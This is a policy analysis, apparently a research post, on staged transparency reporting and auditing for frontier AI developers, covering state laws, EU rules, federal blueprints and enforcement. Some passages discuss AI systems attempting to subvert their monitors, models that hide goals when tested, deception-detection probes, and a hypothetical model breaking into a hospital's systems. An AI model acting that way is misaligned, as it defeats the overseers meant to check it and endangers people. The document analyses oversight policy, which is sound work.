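If reporting is compulsory, Kolt and colleagues would add funding for the government offices that receive the reports, penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and safe harbours, which protect a company from legal liability arising from its participation. Safe harbours could encourage candour, but a broad one could protect a company from liability for the harm it reports. ARI's narrower version is better because developers would face no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but could still be held liable if their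 models hurt someone, even if they had complied with the law.

For internal use of AI, the proposals divide the information between public and confidential reports as follows:

| Proposal | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Redacted summary on misbehaviour by AI systems | Full report, with a separate annex on insider threats |
| Chan and colleagues | Outside estimates of compute use and researcher numbers | Subversion attempts, AI in high-stakes decisions, compute use, and the balance of spending between computing and staff |
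| Charnock and colleagues | High-level summaries of capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance | Details of compute use, safeguards and staff access |
| ARI | Summary on safety, evaluation and oversight; aggregate government reports | Quarterly filings on the automation of research |

Delaney and colleagues, in their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), give a good reason for the confidential annex. A description of how a company vets its staff and monitors access to its models could help a malicious employee. They add that developers deciding what to redact should consider that a misbehaving AI system might also read the published report.

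The proposals differ most on how to report incidents in which an AI system works against its developer. Delaney and colleagues put observed misbehaviour in the part of the report more suitable for a public summary, and want a low bar for including it. Chan and colleagues list subversion attempts among the best candidates for confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals, because publicity could reveal vulnerabilities and damage confidence in a company's products.

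The first concern applies much less to how often a model tried to get past its monitors than to how it succeeded. A rule could therefore make public the number of attempts and the number of tasks monitored, but keep the method confidential. Industry-wide totals would lose too much information. Investors in mining companies could respond to the new reports because they linked citations to particular companies. A combined total for five AI developers would give customers no reason to choose one over another.

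Charnock and colleagues leave part of the division open, and say that developers will have to decide what to publish until the risks are clearer. This is reasonable for a voluntary report, but a law that left the choice to developers would invite selective disclosure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that policymakers consider standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, since companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing.

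### What happens to an omitted item

A rule can let developers skip an item silently, let them write "not applicable", or make them explain the omission. Skipping an item silently takes no effort, and readers have to guess why it is missing. "Not applicable" is better if it is true, but a developer can also write it for an item it would rather avoid.

Delaney and colleagues want developers that omit a category of evidence to explain why it would be uninformative in their case. They cite METR's statement, in its assessment of GPT-5, that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to work as an agent. Readers can dispute this explanation and can tell when it stops being valid, because a more capable successor would need the tests.

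Explanations can easily become standard phrases, as they did under Britain's corporate governance code. A form that demands specific facts for each kind of omission would make this harder:

- **Not done:** why not, and the date by which the developer will do it.
- **Done but withheld:** who did the work and when, who has the full result, and what harm publication could cause.
- **Does not apply:** the fact about the model that makes the item irrelevant, and what change would make it relevant.

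A developer could write that its biology team finished a test on March 3, sent the result to the regulator on March 20, and withheld it from the public because it describes laboratory steps that worked.

Developers can omit arguments as well as data, so Delaney and colleagues propose that each report include the strongest argument against its conclusion that a model is safe. A developer could write a weak counterargument, but if a serious objection later proved correct, readers could see that the developer had left it out.

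### What triggers a new report or a new stage

Within a stage, most of the proposals combine a fixed schedule with reports on important changes. Delaney and colleagues want quarterly reports, plus an update within 14 days whenever something undermines the developer's safety case (its structured argument that a system is acceptably safe), with longer updates for larger increases in risk. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or after a significant change, whichever comes sooner. ARI, borrowing from American rules for listed companies, would require developers to report a material change in how far they have automated their research within four business days of discovering it.

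All three rely on the developer to notice the change and admit that it matters. The fixed schedule limits the harm from a missed change, since a developer that overlooks one in April still has to describe its systems in the next quarterly report.

Moving to the next stage is a larger decision, and each possible trigger has a different weakness:

| Trigger | Advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
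| A date | Companies can plan, and nobody has to make a judgement | AI may advance much faster than the schedule, or the legislature may postpone it |
| A capability level | Duties grow with the danger | Developers have a motive to find that their models fall short |
| An incident | The need is obvious to everyone | Someone may already have been hurt, and companies have a reason not to look |
| Failure of a voluntary stage | Companies get a chance to avoid regulation | Nobody agrees on what counts as failure unless the rule defines it |

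Phasing in reporting requirements on fixed dates suits accounting better than AI, where a five-year timetable written in 2025 would have been out of date within a year. In July 2025 Anthropic was proposing light, flexible transparency rules. Eleven months later, it said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments had to play a more substantial role.

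Governments may act without a rule if a capability arrives before one is written. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI considers the result a de facto licensing scheme and elsewhere complains that the criteria were unspecified. With a capability trigger written in advance, the companies would at least have known what to expect.

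The California legislature passed SB 53 after finding that voluntary reporting was inconsistent, but it had set no test beforehand for when reporting would become compulsory. A voluntary stage would put more pressure on companies if the law, for instance, made an item compulsory unless 80% of covered developers had published it by a certain date.

### The EU's sustainability reporting directive

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which the EU adopted in 2022, requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The EU originally planned to phase it in by stages. According to the vendor CrowAgent, about 11,700 large companies that an earlier directive already covered would report on the 2024 financial year. All other large companies would start with the 2025 financial year and publish their first reports in 2026. A company counted as large if it met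 two of three criteria. The law firm Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* gives the most recent version of these as a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. Smaller listed companies would also have to report.

The first wave began on time. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules, and on April 14 the EU postponed the requirements by two years for companies that hadn't started reporting (Council of the EU, *Simplification*, 2025). By then, many companies in the second wave were more than three months into the first year they were supposed to report on.

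An amending directive published on February 26, 2026, then permanently limited the CSRD to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray estimated that this would remove 90% of companies from the directive's scope, ESG Dive reported. The consultancy Nexio Projects, in *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), puts the figure at roughly 80% and expects the remaining second-wave companies to publish their first reports in 2028.

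For example, a company with 600 employees, a turnover of €100 million and a balance sheet of €60 million originally had to file its first report in 2026. The postponement moved that date to 2028, and now the company does not have to report at all.

The directive's requirements became less demanding as well as narrower in scope. Outside auditors were to start with limited assurance, in which they state that they found no sign of serious error, and later move to reasonable assurance, a positive opinion based on more thorough checks. Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive Published* reports that the EU has dropped the second step, along with the planned standards for particular industries. Companies also gained wider rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

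The later stages of the CSRD were already law, with dates attached, when the EU cut them. Anyone who accepts a weak first stage in return for a strong later one therefore risks never getting the later one. Companies that prepared early also gained less than those that waited, which could make businesses slower to prepare for the next phased rule. The EU may still have been right to cut the directive, since reporting is expensive and a company with 600 employees may have had little to report that anyone needed.

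Each stage of a reporting requirement should be useful even if it turns out to be the last, because a legislature can change or cancel later stages however the law is drafted. An AI law that began with general descriptions of policy and postponed all numbers to a third stage would not meet this standard.

### Four federal blueprints

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and ARI each proposed a federal framework for frontier AI in the United States. All four would start with published safety frameworks, and they differ mainly in what else they include in the first stage. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on June 2, followed by proposals from Anthropic on June 10, Google on June 25 and then ARI.

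| Blueprint | Required first | Deferred | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The common core of the state laws, including model reports, incident reports and audits | Compulsory government tests before release | The government's testing centre has enough expertise and capacity |
| Anthropic | Framework, system cards, incident reports and a risk report every six months; outside evaluation within six months | Capability thresholds, evaluator licensing, possibly stronger powers to block models | Progress in AI and in independent evaluation |
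| Google | Framework, a statement before each major release that the developer followed it, and procedural audits | Common safety standards and audits against them | A new industry-funded regulator adopts the standards |
| ARI | Framework that meets federal minimum standards, government examination, and quarterly filings on research automation | A role for private examiners | A federal official certifies that enough qualified examiners exist |

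OpenAI's blueprint would defer the government tests until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, could carry them out. Deferring them is sensible in principle, because a compulsory test that nobody can run properly is worse than none, but the blueprint sets no date for CAISI to be ready. Even once the tests began, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. If Congress underfunded CAISI, the tests might never begin, or might make little difference if they did.

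Anthropic sets a date for the step that OpenAI leaves open-ended, although for outside evaluators rather than the government. It acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist, but would still require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The first evaluations might be poor, but a firm deadline creates paying customers for evaluators, which may be the quickest way to get more evaluators. Anthropic also wants developers to publish enough of their reasoning for an outsider to reach a view of the risk similar to that of someone with full access, which is a demanding test for a redacted report.

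The first stage of Google's proposal is the least demanding. Until common standards exist, auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework would pass easily. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, a blog post introducing the proposal.

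ARI is the only one of the four to make adequacy central to its first stage. A regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and update them regularly, never letting the public's margin of safety fall below its previous level. The government would also examine developers from the start, without waiting for a private industry to emerge. This approach would protect the public most, but it is probably the hardest to pass and staff. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so its continuation, like the later stages of a staged requirement, is not guaranteed.

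### Weak floors and stronger state laws

Critics of staging worry that the first stage will become permanent. Companies that comply with a modest rule can gain a good reputation with little effort and point to their compliance as proof that the problem is solved. ARI objects that the state laws require developers to publish safety frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. A federal law that copied those requirements could entrench that gap nationwide.

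The usual reply is that the alternative to a modest law is often no law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by a Washington research organisation, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Early stages can also lead to stricter requirements. Illinois added annual audits to California's template, which had none. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come from setting up the process, so later additions should be cheaper for companies and easier to defend politically. This is a fair argument for starting small, but it depends on legislators being free to add requirements later.

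A federal law could take that freedom away from the states by preempting, or overriding, their laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would combine mandatory transparency and outside audits with a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze from another bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the new proposal the best federal safety framework for frontier AI so far, but thinks its sweeping preemption means that, as written, it would do more harm than good.

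Preempting state laws before federal rules are ready could leave a gap in oversight, even if the federal rules were eventually stronger. In its commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warns that preemption can take effect immediately, while evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors take years to develop. It cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. If Congress overrode the state laws in March 2027 but federal audits didn't begin until 2030, Illinois's audits, due from 2028, would never happen, and no developer would have to be audited before the federal audits began.

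OpenAI replies in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the state laws already point in the same direction and that Congress should build them into a single national regime. It also argues that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access for testing advanced models. Both points are reasonable, and its blueprint would override state laws only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. But "in place" could mean that Congress has passed the framework or that the framework works, and the dispute is over which should be required before state laws are overridden.

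Anthropic would allow preemption only for the specific functions Congress had taken over, and only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. ARI would let companies satisfy a state duty by complying with a federal one that covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. States could still require more. ARI's rule fits staged reporting best because each state requirement would apply until an equivalent federal one replaced it. Companies would have to follow several sets of rules in the meantime, but the state laws are similar enough that this shouldn't be a heavy burden.

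### An illustrative three-stage schedule

The following schedule is hypothetical, as are the developer, Larkspur AI, and the federal law that covers it. Larkspur has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, has $300 million in annual revenue and spends $1.4 billion on research. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so Larkspur is covered because of its research spending.

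| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest start | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2030 | January 1, 2032 |
| Starts early if | – | A model reaches a named capability level, a model breaks into an outside organisation's systems, or fewer than half of developers answer the stage 2 items voluntarily by January 2029 | The regulator approves common tests |
| Added to public reports | Framework, model reports, share of training-pipeline changes that human experts review, number of unauthorised actions per 1,000 test runs | Results of misalignment tests, number of subversion attempts | Results of the common tests |
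| Added to confidential reports | Details of internal use, insider-threat annex | Compute used for AI-run research, AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Full test records |
| Developers | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Above 10^25 operations |

The form lists the items for all three stages from the first day, so readers can see what isn't due yet. If the regulator hasn't approved common tests by 2032, developers must publish results from their own tests and describe the methods, so a slow regulator can't postpone the stage indefinitely.

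In its first quarterly report, Larkspur discloses that human experts reviewed 70% of the 2,000 changes to its training pipeline. It also reports three unauthorised actions in 400 test runs, or 7.5 per 1,000. It withholds the result of a biology test but states who ran the test, when the regulator received the result and why publishing it would be dangerous. In June 2028 it starts using a more capable model internally. Its old safety case no longer holds, so it has 14 days to send the regulator a new one.

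On September 10, 2028, another developer's model breaks into a hospital's computer system. Developers get 60 days' notice under the law, so stage 2 begins for every covered developer on November 9, more than a year early. Larkspur objects that it did nothing wrong. The regulator replies that the incident revealed a danger common to all such models, and that the law already listed this trigger.

In 2031, Congress repeals stage 3 to reduce the burden on business. Smaller developers never have to report, and nobody can compare companies on a common test. But Larkspur has been publishing the share of changes that its experts review since 2028. By the time of the repeal, that share has fallen from 70% to 30%. Its customers, competitors and the regulator can all see the decline and ask who is checking the remaining changes.

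## Verifying disclosures and enforcing the duty to report

Larkspur's customers can see its review rate fall from 70% to 30%, but Larkspur is their only source for both figures. Assurance is an independent party's check that a disclosure is true. Its usefulness depends on what the company lets the checker see.

### What a checker can confirm at each depth of access

Anyone can use public documents to confirm that a model report exists, came out on time and agrees with the company's earlier statements. A checker needs internal records and staff interviews to find out whether the company ran the tests it describes, and has to test the model to find out whether it can do something the company says it can't.

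| Access | Claims it can confirm | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Larkspur published its report before release; its new framework drops an old promise | Whether the figures are true |
| Internal records and interviews | Experts reviewed 70% of the changes; managers saw the biology result before they approved the release | Whether the tests could have found the danger |
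| Direct testing of models | The model can write working attack code; its filters stop known tricks | Whether staff followed the release procedure; whether the model has a hidden goal |

More technical access doesn't always reveal more about the company. An outside tester who gets the model to write attack code can't tell from the result whether Larkspur's managers already knew it could. An auditor with the right meeting minutes could find out in an hour, but might not be able to run the test.

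In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) sort a reviewer's evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, help show that a process exists. Operational sources include interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish to see what staff do in practice. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the models themselves.

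To check Larkspur's figure of 70%, an auditor could draw 100 of the 2,000 changes at random and look for evidence that an expert reviewed each one. If the auditor found evidence for 52, the true share would probably be between 42% and 62%, so Larkspur's figure would almost certainly be wrong.

Some evaluators now work inside developers' offices, with roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had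 so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues want these to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. This statement would add almost no burden, and without it readers can't tell whether the redactions removed only security details or the main finding.

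### Claims that testing cannot settle

Some of the properties regulators care about most are absences, such as a model having no hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't establish such an absence. A model that conceals a goal whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model that never had the goal. Better tests may catch more models that hide a goal badly, but a clean result still doesn't prove that a model has no hidden goal. Tests work much better for showing that a model has a capability, because one success is enough.

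Evidence from inside the model might help. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If deception is rare, however, most flags would be wrong. If 10 of a model's 10,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 100 honest responses, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside verifiers rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu think such methods are too immature to close the gap alone.

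Their argument limits what an auditor should certify, but auditors can still use records to check whether a developer ran a test, what the result was and who saw it. An auditor could certify that a developer ran a particular set of tests for hidden goals and reported the results accurately, but no auditor should currently certify that the model has no hidden goals.

### Compliance reviews and assurance levels

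Homewood and colleagues propose that outsiders review whether a company follows its safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether following the framework would keep the risks acceptable.

In the minimalist version of the proposed review, a large accounting firm reads structural sources and grades the company's promises as written, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the more ambitious version, which happens every year, an AI evaluation firm joins the accountants, and they also read procedural documents and interview staff. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive version adds operational and technical evidence and a public summary report.

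The minimalist review may help a company's board, but the public learns almost nothing from it. A company could fail the review and still truthfully announce that it had undergone an independent review, which would suit a company that had adopted the reporting standards in name only.

The more ambitious versions also turn each promise into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. If a company promises to keep a safety case accurate after release, the reviewer might check that two employees are assigned to monitor it and that they meet after every release. This makes a vague framework easier to audit, but if the company chooses the controls, it can choose easy ones.

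Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels, so that readers know how much an auditor's conclusion is worth:

| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Model access through an interface and a few internal documents, for weeks | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
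| 2, moderate | Internal records, interviews and partial access to model internals, for months | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken policies in the areas examined | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Full access to models and records, for years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
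| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible in 2027. The cost figures are loose estimates.

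Level 2 audits are preferable for most of the disclosures that matter here. A level 1 auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself, so it can't catch a developer that writes a good policy and ignores it. A level 2 auditor can catch cherry-picked results by reproducing a sample of the company's tests, which would also address much of the problem of selective disclosure.

California's approach is called "trust but verify", a phrase from the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues advised California to strengthen the system of evaluators and assessors that verification depends on. They expect the state's early decisions, such as how much detail it requires in frameworks and how it sorts through incident reports, to shape its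 oversight for years.

So far California has trusted developers' disclosures much more than it has verified them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without strong third-party verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. That seems right, because evidence of a less obvious violation would have to come from a leak or from the company's own publications.

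### Cost, secrecy, independence and expertise

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing large developers. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share at the leading companies. Senior staff time may be scarcer than money. The cost objection is much stronger for small developers, because part of the cost is fixed regardless of company size.

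A more serious problem is that outside auditors could leak or misuse confidential information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Developers can reduce the risk by making auditors read documents on site, logging every file the auditors open and giving each auditor access to only part of the material. Banking and other security-conscious industries already use outside reviewers under similar controls.

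Auditors also want their clients to hire them again, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A small firm that depends on one AI developer for most of its income would find it especially hard to write a damning report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait through a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation.

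Few organisations have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly for compliance work but poorly for AI expertise, and the reverse for AI evaluation firms, so they recommend combining the two. Few people understand both fields, and some move between research, government and AI developers. Since working on the Carnegie report led by Singer, one of its 13 authors has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

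Employees may withhold the truth from even a good auditor because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or own shares that would lose value. Private interviews help, but an auditor who relies on them should also look for records that could contradict what staff say.

### What outside checks the rules require

SB 53 doesn't require an audit, though it nearly did. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in the bill's August 2025 text, a month before the bill became law.

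California has since added a voluntary scheme. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency must develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm, a completed audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case, which gives companies a modest reason to volunteer. The news site CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

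| Instrument | Outside check | Date | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | None | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit | From January 1, 2028 | Public and state, with redactions |
| EU Code | Model evaluations by independent experts | Already applies to signatories | AI Office |
| White House accord | Audit of internal controls | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Company's own board |

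#### Illinois

The Illinois auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may bar the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, model reports and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would examine the developer's process for handling incidents but wouldn't have to confirm that the developer reported every incident. The law also doesn't set an assurance level, so an auditor could perhaps comply by providing something close to level 1.

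The developer must publish the report with redactions within 30 days and send the state the same version. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. This is a strange omission, because a regulator that suspects a developer of redacting too much has to argue about text it hasn't seen. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, which would also give auditors some practice.

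#### The EU Code and the White House accord

The EU Code's safety chapter generally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. These tests examine the model more than the company, so they could confirm a dangerous capability but would probably not reveal that staff had ignored a promise.

Signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Neither deadline had passed as of early December.

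The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord also has no penalties or supervising agency. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet the deadlines. On January 1, they can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor and describe what access the auditor has.

### Who can act, and how much it could cost

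In all three states, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaking the reporting laws. In California, employees can also sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois penalises a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement, skipping the audit, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no fine under it.

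New York and Illinois share California's maximum of $1 million for a first violation, but raise it to $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Treating a euro as a dollar for simplicity, the maximums compare as follows:

| Annual revenue | California, one violation | Illinois or New York, repeat violation | EU |
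|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2%) | $3 million (0.6%) | $15 million (3%) |
| $20 billion | $1 million (0.005%) | $3 million (0.015%) | $600 million (3%) |

A company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a new model would earn it $10 million a week, skipping a three-week outside test would bring forward $30 million in sales, against a maximum fine of $1 million. Fines for several violations could add up to much more, but the Illinois text doesn't define how to count violations, so a developer that broke the same promise for ten models might have committed one violation or ten.

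The state fines are also small next to the cost of complying. A first-time fine for skipping the Illinois audit might not exceed the price of a level 2 audit. A lawsuit, with its publicity and demands for documents, probably deters the largest companies more than the fine does.

#### The EU AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine, and he expected such corrective orders to outnumber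 large fines in the first year (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though it reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

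The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. Blankvoort and colleagues found this kind of gap from outside in January 2026, but the office can demand an explanation. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines, and if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

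Staffing may limit how often the office does so. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, it has about 145 employees, of whom perhaps 35 work on the most capable models; it probably needs more than 150 for that work. EU salaries make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff.

The rules restrict which outsiders can complain. The office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through a secure inbox. A journalist or researcher who notices a missing document cannot use either route.

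#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can pursue AI developers for unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

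An inquiry does not establish that either company deceived anyone. But a deception case could rest on a voluntary promise, so a company might still face legal action over a commitment it keeps out of its SB 53 compliance document.

### The incentive to promise vaguely

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to four weeks of outside testing before every release, and another commits to outside testing "where appropriate". Each then gives its next model one week of outside testing. The first developer has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second would pass a compliance audit.

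The leading developers' policies already contain wording like this. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for them "when available and feasible". OpenAI's text dates from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the original cause. But it gives these companies little reason to become more specific, and it gives their lawyers a good reason to advise against doing so.

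One remedy is a law that requires each framework to state who does the outside testing, how long it lasts and what result would delay a release, but lets the developer choose the answers. Legislators wouldn't have to decide how many weeks of testing are enough, and a developer that chose one week would have to defend that choice if a rival chose four. A developer could still choose very low numbers, so a regulator might eventually need to set a minimum.

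Auditors could help even without new legislation. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers highlight commitments too vague to assess. If Illinois auditors published a list of these commitments, a developer with 40 of them could no longer present a clean audit as proof of good practice.

Safe harbours would address the fear of punishment more directly. Illinois exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading claims. It has no such exemption for a developer that breaks its own framework, although the fine depends on the severity of the violation. Legislators could reduce or waive the fine when a developer promptly reports that it missed a commitment stricter than the legal minimum. This relief should not cover repeated failures or concealment, because companies could then get credit for ambitious promises they never meant to keep. Victims should still be able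 to sue.

Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that someone will expose a broken promise. In Illinois, a developer can't retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation to the state, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Covered employees are only those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who saw a colleague skip a test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

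Vague frameworks weaken this protection too. An employee can report that a developer released a model after one week of testing instead of the promised four. If the developer promised only to test "where appropriate", the employee has no clear violation to report, and must instead have reasonable cause to believe that the company's conduct poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.
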